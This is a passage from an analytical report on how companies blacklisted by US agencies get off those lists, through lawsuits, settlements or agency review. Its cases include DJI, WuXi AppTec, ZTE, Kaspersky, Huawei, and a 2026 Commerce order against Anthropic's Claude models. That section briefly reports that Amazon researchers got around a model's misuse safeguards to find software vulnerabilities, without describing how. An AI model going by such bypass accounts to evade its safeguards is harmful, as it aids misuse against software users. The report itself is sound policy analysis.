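The Pentagon must also support its factual findings with "substantial evidence", meaning evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate, even if the judge would have reached a different conclusion. Judges defer even more to the government on national security. One sound reason is enough to keep a company on the list, so the company has to defeat every reason the Pentagon gave.

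However, a court can uphold the Pentagon's decision only for the reasons the Pentagon gave at the time. Neither the Pentagon's lawyers nor the judge can add new ones.

A lawsuit can take years, so a company may ask for a preliminary injunction at the start. It has to show that it will probably win, that it will suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and that an injunction would be fair and in the public interest. Harm is irreparable if winning later could not make up for it. Lost sales usually don't qualify because a court can award damages, but companies can rarely recover damages from the federal government. Sales lost to a listing can therefore count if they are large and already happening.

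A company can also argue that the government violated the Constitution by damaging its reputation and taking away a legal right without first giving it a chance to reply.

### Why Xiaomi won and DJI and Hesai did not

The old law helped Xiaomi because it had no category for military-civil fusion contributors, so the Pentagon had to show ties of ownership, control or affiliation. The Pentagon's evidence was thin, mainly a state award to Xiaomi's founder and the company's investments in 5G and artificial intelligence. Judge Rudolph Contreras also found errors in the Pentagon's reasoning that did "not inspire confidence in the fastidiousness" of its process. Xiaomi could also show urgent harm, because the investment ban would have forced Americans to sell its shares. Instead of continuing the case, the Pentagon agreed with Xiaomi in May 2021 to an order that cancelled the listing.

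DJI, by contrast, had been listed for two years when it sued, and the Pentagon had already refused its petition to be removed. The company did not win quick relief, and its case went to a full ruling on the evidence, which by then included a finding under the newer category. China's economic planning agency had recognised DJI as a "National Enterprise Technology Center", a status that comes with tax breaks and subsidies.

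DJI argued that there was no proof it had received those benefits. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), Judge Bradley Garcia of the D.C. Circuit, writing for a unanimous panel, rejected this argument. The Pentagon had relied on a news article stating that the centres receive the benefits, and he found it reasonable to infer that DJI did too. There were 1,636 such centres according to the article, so the same reasoning could apply to many companies. DJI said that Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell also had the status, but the court held that the Pentagon need not investigate every similar company before listing one.

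DJI won one point on appeal. The Pentagon had blacked out its whole explanation of how DJI contributes to China's defence industry, and the district judge, Paul Friedman, had relied instead on evidence from elsewhere in the file. The appeals court ruled that he could not do that and sent the case back so that he could read the secret explanation, which may well support the listing.

Hesai came closer to getting off the list. In August 2024, three months after Hesai sued, the Financial Times reported that the Pentagon would remove the company because government lawyers had concluded that they could not win, according to WTTL's *Chinese Sensor Firm Gets DoD Relief*. On 15 October the Pentagon removed Hesai but relisted it on new grounds the same day, so the removal does not count as a practical return. James Tysse, Hesai's lawyer, recalled in Todd (2026), in *Litigators of the Week*, that his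 team was "briefly elated, and then crushed" within hours.

Judge Friedman ruled for the Pentagon in July 2025. He found that the lack of advance notice had not harmed Hesai, partly because the company had sent letters rebutting the Pentagon's main claims, according to MLex's *Hesai Technology denied judgment against US DOD in APA case* (2025). The D.C. Circuit reversed him in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026). Garcia, again writing for a unanimous panel, held that the Pentagon must tell a company before listing it, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond. Hesai's earlier letters could not have answered the new grounds of October 2024, which differed from the old ones in important ways.

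DJI had lost a similar constitutional claim four days earlier. Its lawyers had argued only that the listing broadly shut the company out of its business, which is hard to claim for the leader of the world drone market. Hesai's lawyers argued instead that the law automatically bars listed companies from certain government contracts, and that was enough. DJI faces the same bar but forfeited that argument by not making it properly on appeal.

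Even so, the court cited its practice in earlier national security cases and left Hesai on the list while the Pentagon corrects its procedure. The yearly updates to the list make the wait longer. Both companies were challenging older decisions, and in June 2026 the Pentagon listed them again with new justifications. The court held that this did not end their lawsuits, but a final win against an old decision might still leave the newer one in place.

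DJI would gain less from removal than most companies because it faces other restrictions on selling in the United States, including an entry on the Covered List.

### How WuXi AppTec got off

In August 2024, WuXi AppTec briefed Pentagon officials on its business and answered their follow-up questions, and the January 2025 list did not include it. After Congress widened the criteria for listing, the company asked for another meeting, which took place in November 2025. It did not know that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg had already told Congress in October that the Pentagon should list it.

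WuXi AppTec appeared in the withdrawn February draft and again in the June list. Both times the Pentagon gave the same one-sentence justification, that SASAC indirectly owned the company and that the company was indirectly affiliated with the military and with SASTIND, the agency that oversees China's defence research. WuXi AppTec sued three days after the June listing and saw the internal report supporting that justification only after it had sued.

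The main claim in the Pentagon's report was that AVIC, a state-owned aircraft maker, held 5.32% of WuXi AppTec through an investment fund. In *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), Chief Judge James Boasberg of the federal district court in Washington called this "flat-out wrong". The Pentagon's source, a 2019 web post, had reported that WuXi AppTec shares made up 5.32% of the fund's portfolio. The company calculated that the fund's holding was worth about $200,000, or 0.001% of WuXi AppTec's shares. A 5.32% stake in the company would have been worth about $850 million, more than 40 times everything the fund owned.

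The claims of affiliation had a similar flaw. The Pentagon described five sets of drug studies in a Chinese government table as research that WuXi AppTec conducted with universities under SASTIND's supervision. The table listed the company only as a third-party laboratory. Other companies had applied for approval, and hospitals had run the studies. The same table listed the University of Michigan as the applicant for a study at one of those hospitals, a closer role than WuXi AppTec's. The Pentagon based the link to the military on a single additional study, at a military hospital, with the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk as the applicant.

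Boasberg ruled only that the Pentagon had never considered the stake that its sources described. He did not rule that WuXi AppTec had no military ties, or that such a small stake could never amount to ownership. The law sets no minimum stake, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out, though another judge had read it in DJI's case as requiring some degree of control. Judges let the Pentagon draw a debatable conclusion from a source it has read correctly, as in DJI's case, but the Pentagon had misread its source on WuXi AppTec.

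The company also had unusually good evidence of harm. About 70% of its revenue comes from American customers, many of which hold federal contracts or grants. Within weeks of the listing, customers were pausing projects, cancelling contracts and moving work to competitors. The government argued that these losses were small beside annual revenue of $6.7 billion. Boasberg responded that the losses were still growing, and that customers who left were unlikely to return even if the company were removed from the list. Few would want to switch back, because changing suppliers in the middle of drug development can mean validating the manufacturing process again and filing new papers with the drug regulator.

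On 7 August, 60 days after the listing, the judge granted the injunction and required the company to post a one-dollar bond. He also refused to pause the order during an appeal.

WuXi AppTec formally stayed on the list for another three months, until a notice in the Federal Register removed it on 9 November. The company announced the removal the next day. *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order* (Zhang, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes the notice as making the removal "without prejudice to relisting". The company said Feinberg had decided to remove it to comply with the court's order, according to Yicai Global's *US DOD Removes WuXi AppTec From 'Chinese Military Company' List* (2026). The injunction had only suspended the listing, so the Pentagon may have gone further than it had to.

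WuXi AppTec's case therefore has two dates. The listing was suspended after 60 days and formally removed after 154.

WuXi AppTec could still face American national security repercussions after the Pentagon removed it from the 1260H list of Chinese military companies, although Barrie (2026) wrote in *Pentagon drops WuXi AppTec from Chinese military company list* that it no longer would. The BIOSECURE Act of December 2025 will restrict federal money for "biotechnology companies of concern", and the White House budget office must name the first of them by 18 December 2026. A company can qualify by being on the 1260H list, but the budget office can also name an unlisted company if it finds that a foreign adversary's government controls or directs the company and that the company poses a security risk (Ropes & Gray, 2026).

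The Pentagon could also list WuXi AppTec again, since the injunction left it free to do so on an accurate reading of the evidence. Since the Hesai ruling, it would first have to give the company notice and a chance to reply, so a second listing probably wouldn't come as a surprise.

### Quick relief, slow suits and no suit

| Approach | Companies | Off the list | Time from suing to removal |
|---|---|---|---|
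| Won an early injunction | Xiaomi, Luokung, WuXi AppTec | 3 of 3 | About three to five months |
| Sued without one | AMEC, Hesai, DJI, YMTC | 1 of 4 | Four months for AMEC; the others were still listed one to two and a half years after suing |
| Never sued | Nearly everyone else on the list | Mostly subsidiaries with no American business | Not applicable |

Alibaba's lawsuit is too recent to place in the table. The top row contains only companies that won, so it cannot be used to estimate how often requests for an injunction succeed. No company is known to have been refused an injunction over these lists, but there are only three cases. Even if the chance of winning were one in two, three wins in a row would happen one time in eight.

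In every case where a company was removed from the list after suing, the Pentagon stopped defending the listing before a judge had ruled on the full evidence. Xiaomi was formally removed 74 days after winning its injunction, and WuXi AppTec 94 days after winning its own.

An annual removal rate allows a comparison with companies that did not sue. Counting from the date each sued to early December 2026, and assuming that YMTC and Alibaba are still listed, the six companies that challenged the 1260H list itself have spent about 6.9 years on it:

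2 removals ÷ 6.9 vendor-years ≈ 0.29, or about 29% a year.

That is far above the 0.4% for companies generally. Most of the gap probably comes from who sues.

Many companies on the list have no case because they plainly meet the legal test. SASAC openly owns and controls AVIC, COSCO and China Mobile, for example. The companies that sue tend to be private ones with a looser connection to the Chinese state. They also tend to have a lot to lose in the United States, whereas a provincial manufacturer that sells nothing to Americans has little reason to pay for a lawsuit. WuXi AppTec depends on American customers, while Hesai and Alibaba have shares listed in New York.

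Even fewer companies win an injunction, because they need both a badly flawed listing and losses they can document. A company with DJI's record could not have matched WuXi AppTec's result by filing the same motion, because DJI had already been listed for two years and was still the market leader, which would have made irreparable harm hard to prove.

The Pentagon also affects the results by choosing which listings to defend. It dropped Xiaomi's listing, and it removed AMEC without waiting for a ruling, but it found new grounds for listing Hesai. Counts of removals also miss companies that persuade the Pentagon not to list them. WuXi AppTec's August 2024 briefing may have kept it off the list for 17 months, and companies that avoid listing permanently this way leave no public record.

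The published justification is the most useful evidence for a company that is already listed. The Pentagon listed both Alibaba and Baidu as "indirectly affiliated" with SASAC. Boasberg doubted that the law covers indirect affiliation but did not decide the point. The Pentagon also called both companies military-civil fusion contributors because of ties to China's industry ministry. Either ground could be enough to justify a listing, so Alibaba has to defeat both.

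Future challengers may find it harder to win. WuXi AppTec won because of errors that it could have corrected in a single letter if it had seen the report in time. The Hesai ruling now requires the Pentagon to show companies its unclassified evidence before listing them, which should prevent some bad listings and leave the rest better supported in court.

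## Reversal by settlement

In a settlement, the government lifts a blacklisting in exchange for something from the vendor, such as money, a product change or a promise that officials can check. Nobody has to decide whether the blacklisting was justified. The Commerce Department has ended three prominent blacklistings this way, after 18, 89 and 386 days. Two involved ZTE, and the third involved Anthropic's AI models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

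### ZTE's first deal, 2016–17

When the Commerce Department added ZTE to the Entity List on 8 March 2016, it based its case on the company's own internal proposal to send controlled American goods to Iran through shell companies (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Additions to the Entity List*, 2016). ZTE could hardly deny the charge, but it could settle by admitting the conduct, ending it and paying a penalty.

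The listing cut off ZTE's supply of American components, which pushed the company to negotiate, according to the Benton Institute's *ZTE to Pay $892 Million to U.S.* Sixteen days later, Commerce restored supplies to ZTE's two main companies with a temporary licence, in exchange for "binding commitments". Commerce could renew the licence only if it judged that ZTE was keeping those commitments and cooperating, and each extension lasted a few months at most. ZTE therefore kept receiving supplies during a year of negotiation, but knew that the ban would return if Commerce let the licence expire.

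ZTE and the U.S. government announced a deal on 7 March 2017. ZTE agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to break sanctions law, obstructing justice and making a false statement, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *ZTE Corporation Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay Over $430.4 Million*. It paid about $430 million to settle the criminal case, $361 million to Commerce and about $101 million to the Treasury, for a total of $892 million. ZTE had shipped about $32 million of American goods to Iran, so the total was roughly 28 times their value. It also accepted three years of probation under an independent monitor, another $300 million penalty that it would owe only if it broke the terms, and a seven-year denial order that Commerce suspended.

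For this deal, three departments had to settle, a court had to approve the plea, and the End-User Review Committee had to agree unanimously to take ZTE off the Entity List. The committee found that ZTE had met its commitments on time and cooperated. The removal took effect on 29 March, 22 days after the announcement, so nearly all of the 386 days were spent reaching the deal.

### ZTE's second deal, 2018

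The committee had relied on false information. In November 2016, while operating under temporary licences, ZTE had written to Commerce about how it was disciplining 39 employees involved in the violations, and it wrote again in July 2017. On 6 March 2018 ZTE admitted that both letters contained false statements, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018). When the U.S. Commerce Department (2018) activated the suspended denial order on 15 April, it announced that ZTE had paid the employees their full bonuses and had not issued the letters of reprimand.

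ZTE shut down most of its operations in May. That month President Trump said he had instructed Commerce to help get the company "back into business", according to International Trade Insights' *Commerce Strikes Deal with Chinese Telecom Company ZTE* (2018). He described lifting the ban as part of trade negotiations with China.

Commerce approved a new settlement on 8 June, 54 days after the ban began. ZTE had to pay another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, and replace the entire board and senior leadership of both its main companies. It also had to accept a compliance team that Commerce would choose and that would report to Commerce for ten years. The total penalty of $2.29 billion in AJOT's *ZTE Board, Management Changes and Strictest BIS Compliance Requirements Ever* includes the escrow money, which ZTE loses only if it breaks the terms. Excluding the escrow money, ZTE paid about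 $1.9 billion over the two deals.

Commerce agreed in advance to lift the ban once ZTE had paid the $1 billion and funded the escrow account, so the length of the last stage depended on how fast ZTE could find the money. ZTE had 60 days for the payment and 90 for the escrow, but it finished both in 35, and the ban ended on 13 July. Richard Majauskas, the acting assistant secretary for export enforcement, signed the orders that activated the ban, approved the settlement and ended the ban. He did not need the committee's vote, because the ban was a denial order and ZTE was no longer on the Entity List.

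Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said on television, "We still retain the power to shut them down again," according to Fortune's *China's ZTE to Pay $1.4 Billion U.S. Fine* (2018). If ZTE breaks the terms before the ten-year period ends in 2028, Commerce can take the escrow money and impose a new ten-year ban.

### Congress tries to undo the deal

Seven senators from both parties, including Tom Cotton and Chris Van Hollen, proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill to restore the export ban on ZTE. It would also have barred federal agencies from buying from ZTE and Huawei (Van Hollen's office, *Van Hollen Announces Bipartisan ZTE Amendment on Defense Bill*). The Senate passed the bill with the amendment by 85 votes to 10 in June 2018 (Good Morning America, *Senate votes overwhelmingly to reverse White House deal with Chinese telecom ZTE*).

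The Senate was probably less willing to fight over ZTE than that vote suggests, because senators were voting on the whole defence bill. The House version had only the purchasing ban. On 19 July, six days after Commerce lifted the export ban, House and Senate negotiators agreed to leave the president's deal alone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress to leave Trump's deal with China's ZTE untouched* (2018). The final bill kept the purchasing ban, which still applies.

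The White House had lobbied hard against the Senate's version. Some in Congress also pointed to an unfavourable cost estimate from the Congressional Budget Office, but a congressional source quoted in *Congress Caves to Trump in Fight Over China's ZTE* (2018) called that a convenient excuse and said lawmakers could have found the money. Timing probably mattered too, because ZTE had already paid and met the conditions by the time the negotiators decided, and a new ban would have punished it anyway.

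### The June 2026 order on Claude Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable was for the general public and has strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence for a particular product or customer. Commerce cannot put an American company on the Entity List, but it can restrict the company's exports this way. Anthropic now needed a licence to give either model to any foreign national anywhere, including those on its own staff. It had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could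 not reliably check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone.

The government acted after Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, reported that its researchers had got around Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents this account, in which Anthropic "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety", alongside the company's.

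The administration was also worried about who could use Mythos. It demanded a full account of the roughly 50 to 150 organisations with access, according to *How the US vs. Anthropic Standoff on Claude Fable Ended* (2026), an analysis by the forecasting company FutureSearch. Lutnick based his letter partly on a rule about foreign military intelligence but did not explain which military uses the models would serve.

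Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could also find them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company argued that no developer can make safeguards impossible to bypass, so recalling a model over one narrow failure would halt new releases across the industry. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

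Anthropic's later tests support its view of the Amazon report, because every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the most worrying result. But Anthropic also describes Mythos as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. The government therefore had good reason to care whether Fable's safeguards would hold, even if the Amazon report was weak evidence that they would not.

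### What each side gave up

At first the administration wanted safeguards that were nearly impossible to bypass. By 18 June it had conceded that no model could meet that standard, and the two sides had begun work on a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is. The next day, according to FutureSearch, President Trump said he no longer considered the company a danger to the country, though it might have been one a week earlier.

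Lutnick released the models in two steps. On 26 June he let Anthropic give Mythos to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July.

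In exchange, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens what users ask Fable to do. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), in more than 99% of cases the classifier blocks the technique Amazon reported, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to look for security risks, to tell the government about malicious activity and to work with it on standards for future releases. It also offered government testers earlier access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power.

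Anthropic paid no fine and admitted no violation. According to the company, Commerce's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that strong, the classifier may have mattered mostly because it gave the government a visible result it could cite.

Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the restriction if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Commerce set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal, and that the exact commitments remain secret. ZTE's settlement, by contrast, has published conditions and an end date.

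This report counts a formal removal for both models after 18 days. Mythos took longer to return in practice. On 30 June only approved American organisations had it back, and Anthropic was still discussing its other partners with the government. Mythos had never been on general sale, so this limited return was closer to its availability before the order than it might seem.

### Are settlements the fastest route?

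The table compares the settlements with the quickest reversals by other routes, all measured from the day the blacklisting began.

| Case | Route | First relief | Formal removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Settlement | 14 days, for some Mythos users | 18 days |
| Arrow China, 2025 | Agency review | At removal | About a month |
| ZTE, 2018 | Settlement | 54 to 89 days, for existing equipment | 89 days |
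| Xiaomi, 2021 | Court | 57 days | 131 days |
| Luokung, 2021 | Court | 111 days | About five months |
| WuXi AppTec, 2026 | Court | 60 days | 154 days |
| Sandvine, 2024 | Agency review | At removal | About eight months |
| Atempo, 2025–26 | Agency review | At removal | About eleven months |
| ZTE, 2016–17 | Settlement | 16 days | 386 days |

Settlements produced both the fastest and the slowest formal removals in the table. First relief came within about two weeks in two of the three settlement cases, while the quickest injunction took eight weeks. A negotiating vendor can get a temporary licence as soon as officials think it is serious about settling, whereas a judge has to hear both sides before granting an injunction.

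The comparison makes settlements look more effective than they are, because it includes only talks that succeeded. Companies seldom announce failed negotiations, so nobody can calculate the success rate. The routes also overlap. Arrow China left the Entity List partly because of its compliance promises, and Xiaomi agreed its final removal with the Pentagon only after a judge had ruled in its favour. ZTE's 2017 removal is already in the Entity List counts, so a combined total should include it only once.

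The type of restriction probably explains much of the difference in speed. Lutnick could undo a letter with another letter, but ZTE's 2017 removal had to wait for the end of a five-year criminal investigation. Anthropic also had a head start because it had worked with the government on pre-release model evaluations for nearly two years, and Commerce already had a centre that could test the new safeguards.

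Settlements can also fail, as ZTE's first did after little more than a year. Commerce is not known to have used its power to reimpose the ban since the second settlement.

### What made the deals possible

The two quick deals needed only one department's consent. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that "is informed" letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, according to S&P Global (2026).

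The Pentagon had already excluded Anthropic as a supply-chain risk when Commerce issued its order. Two days after the order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that his department had kicked the company out "forever". Commerce settled 16 days later, but it had no power to lift the Pentagon's exclusion, which stayed in place.

The president can speed up a settlement. At least six weeks before ZTE's ban ended, Trump said he wanted the company back in business, and he called Anthropic safe 11 days before Lutnick withdrew the order. Both statements came before the vendor had met the final conditions. A public change of tone from the president may therefore be a better early sign of a settlement than progress on the technical problem.

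The vendor also needs to offer something officials can check. Commerce could confirm that ZTE had paid its fine and replaced its board, and it could test Anthropic's classifier. The weak point in ZTE's first deal was a promise to discipline staff, which Commerce could verify only by asking the company. In the second deal, Commerce put its own compliance team inside ZTE.

Both sides also need to be losing something. ZTE was close to collapse, and the Chinese government had made ZTE's rescue a demand in the trade talks, so Trump could use the ban to bargain. Anthropic's best models were offline while it prepared to go public. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that open hostility with the administration could have hurt the share sale. Rozenshtein argues that the government also wanted a quick end, because a long ban could have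 shaken confidence in the American AI industry.

Neither side could count on winning in court either. The Export Control Reform Act had left Esquel with few arguments and would have limited Anthropic's too. But Commerce was on uncertain legal ground, because its rules have usually treated cloud computing as a service outside export controls, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* Another company, Legion Legaltech, raised this point in a lawsuit filed on 23 June, a week before the order ended.

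The government can gain from a settlement even after it lifts the restriction. Kessler told Congress that AI companies now know his bureau has ways to limit their models if they do not cooperate voluntarily before release. One brief order against Anthropic may have made that threat credible to its competitors.

### Vendors accused of serving a hostile state

Companies such as Huawei and DJI have a harder time settling, because the U.S. government objects mainly to the power that China's government could have over them. A company can stop shipping goods to Iran or retrain a classifier, but it cannot credibly promise to disobey its own government. A fine does not reduce that risk, and a monitor can report what a company has done but cannot predict what Beijing might order it to do.

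Several lawmakers made this argument against the ZTE deal in 2018, saying the payments did not address their security concerns, according to the South China Morning Post's *Two US lawmakers criticise watered-down Senate bill that allows ZTE to survive*. ZTE's record partly supports them. The company twice settled charges about its conduct, but neither settlement addressed concerns about Chinese equipment in government networks, and Congress kept the purchasing ban in the defence bill.

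The law can also leave little to negotiate. Placement on the 1260H list depends largely on a company's ownership and ties, so better behaviour alone would not get a company removed. The Pentagon is not known to have removed any company from the list in exchange for promises.

These vendors also have less leverage, because the United States often loses little by keeping them out, and an official who makes a deal with one can expect a fight in Congress. ZTE overcame these obstacles in 2018 only because its government was negotiating a much larger trade deal with Washington. A Chinese vendor's chance of a settlement therefore depends heavily on what Beijing can offer and whether it is willing to offer it for one company. When the objection is to who controls a company, the other remedy is to change its owner, which costs the existing owners far more than a fine.

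## Bans written into law or stacked in layers

Commerce had imposed the 2018 export ban on ZTE itself, so it could end it. It could not lift the purchasing ban that Congress passed a month later, and eight years on, ZTE still cannot sell to federal agencies. Several other vendors also face bans from more than one body, including at least one ban in which Congress named the company. Kaspersky has faced such a combination since 2017 and Huawei since 2019, and neither is known to have had any of those bans lifted.

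### Kaspersky's two lawsuits

In September 2017 the acting secretary of homeland security told most federal agencies to start removing Kaspersky's antivirus software within 90 days. Antivirus software has deep access to the computers it protects, and Russian law lets intelligence agencies demand help from Kaspersky and intercept traffic on Russian networks. Officials worried that the Russian government could use the software to get into federal computers, with or without the company's cooperation.

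The directive gave Kaspersky about two months to respond, and the department made it final in December. A few days later President Trump signed a defence act whose section 1634 barred every federal agency from using Kaspersky's products or services from October 2018. The directive had covered only products sold under Kaspersky's name and had exempted national security systems, but the law had neither limit.

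Kaspersky sued over both the directive and the law. It could challenge the directive under the Administrative Procedure Act, the same act WuXi AppTec later used to win its injunction. That act doesn't cover Congress, which is not an agency, so Kaspersky could challenge the law only on constitutional grounds. It argued that section 1634 was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named person or group without a trial.

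Kaspersky lost both cases in the D.C. Circuit in November 2018. Tatel (2018) explained for the court in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* that a law is a bill of attainder only if it singles someone out and punishes them. The government conceded that section 1634 singled out Kaspersky, so the court had to decide whether it also punished the company. Judges ask whether the law resembles historical punishments such as banishment or confiscation, whether Congress meant to punish, and, most importantly, whether the burden reasonably serves a purpose other than punishment.

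Protecting federal computers was clearly such a purpose, and Congress had heard experts warn about Kaspersky before it acted. The company suggested milder options, such as an expiry date, an exemption for its services, or a ban that would end if it left Russia. It also pointed to debarment, the ordinary procedure for excluding a contractor. Judge Tatel answered that debarment would stop new contracts but leave the software on government machines, and that Congress did not have to choose the mildest option.

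Kaspersky's historical argument also failed. The laws that the Supreme Court had struck down as bills of attainder had punished people, including Confederate sympathisers and communists, and Tatel doubted that a company suffers disgrace in the same way. He compared the ban to "a customer's decision to take its business elsewhere". Kaspersky cited a few public remarks by Senator Jeanne Shaheen, who had sponsored the ban, as evidence that Congress wanted to punish it, but Tatel found that the remarks expressed concern about security.

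Kaspersky's suit over the directive failed because Section 1634 already forbade everything the directive forbade. Cancelling the directive would not have let Kaspersky sell anything to the government, and federal courts will not hear a case in which winning would change nothing. The judges therefore never considered whether the directive was justified.

A vendor with two overlapping bans therefore has to defeat the wider one first, and it has few arguments against that ban if it is a statute. WuXi AppTec won because a judge compared the Pentagon's report with its sources and found a mistake. In the Kaspersky case, Judge Tatel consulted the congressional hearings only to learn what Congress had heard, and did not decide whether it was true. A company that Congress has named because of a factual error has no obvious way to get a judge to correct the error.

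Other agencies then added bans of their own. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) put Kaspersky on its Covered List on 25 March 2022 (*Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Additions to the List*, 2022). The listing relied on the security finding in the 2017 directive, which the courts had declined to review. In June 2024 Commerce banned Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to anyone in the United States and put several Kaspersky companies on the Entity List. In July 2024 the FCC made a second Covered List entry based on Commerce's findings.

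In 2018, Tatel had stressed that private customers could still buy Kaspersky's products, which helped the government win. Commerce's sales ban ended that freedom in 2024, but Kaspersky could not use the same constitutional argument against Commerce, because the Constitution's ban on bills of attainder applies only to legislatures. The company began closing its American business that July. A vendor that has left the market has less reason to spend money on getting back in, and fewer customers who would ask the government to let it return.

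### Huawei and section 889

Section 889 of the defence act of August 2018 bars federal agencies from buying telecoms and surveillance equipment made by five Chinese companies: Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. Since August 2020 it has also barred agencies from contracting with companies that use the equipment, so it affects many private buyers that want federal work.

Officials can extend section 889 to other companies they find to be connected to the Chinese government, and can reverse those findings if the facts change, but they cannot lift the ban on the companies that Congress named. As Huawei argued when it challenged the law in 2019, the ban on the company would stay in place even if officials concluded that it had no connection to the Chinese government.

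Huawei sued in Texas, arguing in part that section 889 was a bill of attainder. A federal judge ruled against the company in February 2020, in *Huawei Technologies USA, Inc. et al v. United States of America* (Mazzant, 2020). Contracting with the government "is a privilege, not a constitutionally guaranteed right", he wrote, according to the news site MeriTalk. Huawei lost another case in June 2021, when a federal appeals court upheld an FCC rule against spending telecoms subsidies on equipment from companies that the agency considers security threats.

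Under Section 889, agency heads could grant one-time waivers that ran out by August 2022, and the director of national intelligence can still grant others. A waiver lets an agency keep a contractor that hasn't finished replacing its Huawei equipment. It helps the contractor far more than Huawei, so it should not count as a step towards reversal.

A few days after Commerce added Huawei to the Entity List in May 2019, it issued a temporary licence that let American suppliers continue to support existing Huawei networks and phones. It extended the licence several times, then let it lapse in August 2020. ZTE's temporary licence had ended in the company's removal from the list because Commerce tied the licence to a settlement. Huawei's licence mainly gave customers, including small rural phone companies in the United States, time to find other suppliers. Forecasters should therefore check whether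 a temporary licence depends on anything the vendor does.

Since 2020 Huawei's suppliers have needed individual licences, and the approval figures for 2020–21 show that many got them. But the bans on Huawei equipment inside the United States have kept growing.

| Date | New restriction on Huawei equipment |
|---|---|
| 12 March 2021 | The FCC puts Huawei on the first Covered List |
| November 2022 | The FCC stops approving new models from companies on the list |
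| 26 June 2026 | The FCC bans imports and sales of models it approved before November 2022 |
| 13 October 2026 | The FCC extends its rules to devices made by others that contain a listed company's chips or similar components |

The October rule took effect quickly. On 22 October the FCC refused entry to a video transmitter and a dashboard camera because they contained chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary (Smalley, 2026, *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei*). Americans who already own Huawei equipment can still use it.

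### How old bans make new ones easier

The FCC took only three months to impose the June 2026 ban. It opened the proceeding on 27 March, stopped taking comments on 6 May and issued the ban on 26 June, according to the drone news site DroneXL (2026).

Each ban reduced the cost of the next one. Some businesses objected to the cost of a later ban, including camera installers who reported holding Hikvision stock worth between $28,000 and $500,000. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology* (2026) rejected these objections partly because the companies listed in 2021 had received no new approvals for over three years, and buyers had found alternatives in that time. The agency also noted that Commerce had already banned products containing Kaspersky software.

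Nobody who commented disputed the security concerns. By then most large American phone companies had no commercial interest in defending Huawei, and CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, agreed that the ban would reduce security risks. In 2018, by contrast, American suppliers and the Chinese government both wanted ZTE back in business quickly. A vendor's best chance of reversal may therefore come early, before its American customers have replaced it.

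### Hikvision's partial victory

Hikvision and Dahua, two surveillance camera makers named in section 889, challenged their place on the Covered List and the FCC's refusal to approve new models. The D.C. Circuit (2024) upheld their listing but ruled partly for them on the approvals.

The companies argued that their cameras did not belong on the list under the law that created it. But in 2021 Congress had passed the Secure Equipment Act, which told the FCC to finish a rule it had already proposed, and that proposal included the list with Hikvision's cameras on it. The court held that Congress had thereby approved the list's contents, which left the companies nothing to challenge. Congress can evidently protect an agency's blacklisting from review without debating the vendor again.

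The ban on the cameras was narrower than the one on Huawei's equipment. The listing applies only if the buyer uses them for public safety, the security of government buildings, the surveillance of critical infrastructure or other national security purposes. The FCC had defined critical infrastructure to include anything "connected to" a critical system. The judges found this so broad that it could cover coffee shops and dry cleaners, according to a commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation, and they told the FCC to write a new definition.

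Hikvision won that ruling in April 2024, but by June 2026 it still could not bring new models to the American market. To get them approved, it must first show the FCC a plan for keeping them out of the forbidden uses. The FCC cannot judge such plans until it has defined critical infrastructure, and by that June it had neither adopted a new definition nor approved a plan.

The ruling did soften the June 2026 ban on older models. The FCC allowed Hikvision to keep selling them for ordinary uses, and it suspended the ban on sales for monitoring critical infrastructure until it defines critical infrastructure. The agency can end this partial relaxation by finishing its own rule. Hikvision has also asked the D.C. Circuit to decide whether the FCC may take already approved equipment off the market (Dreid, 2026, *FCC Overstepping Authority In Device Denials, Hikvision Says*).

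### Drones that left the Covered List, and DJI

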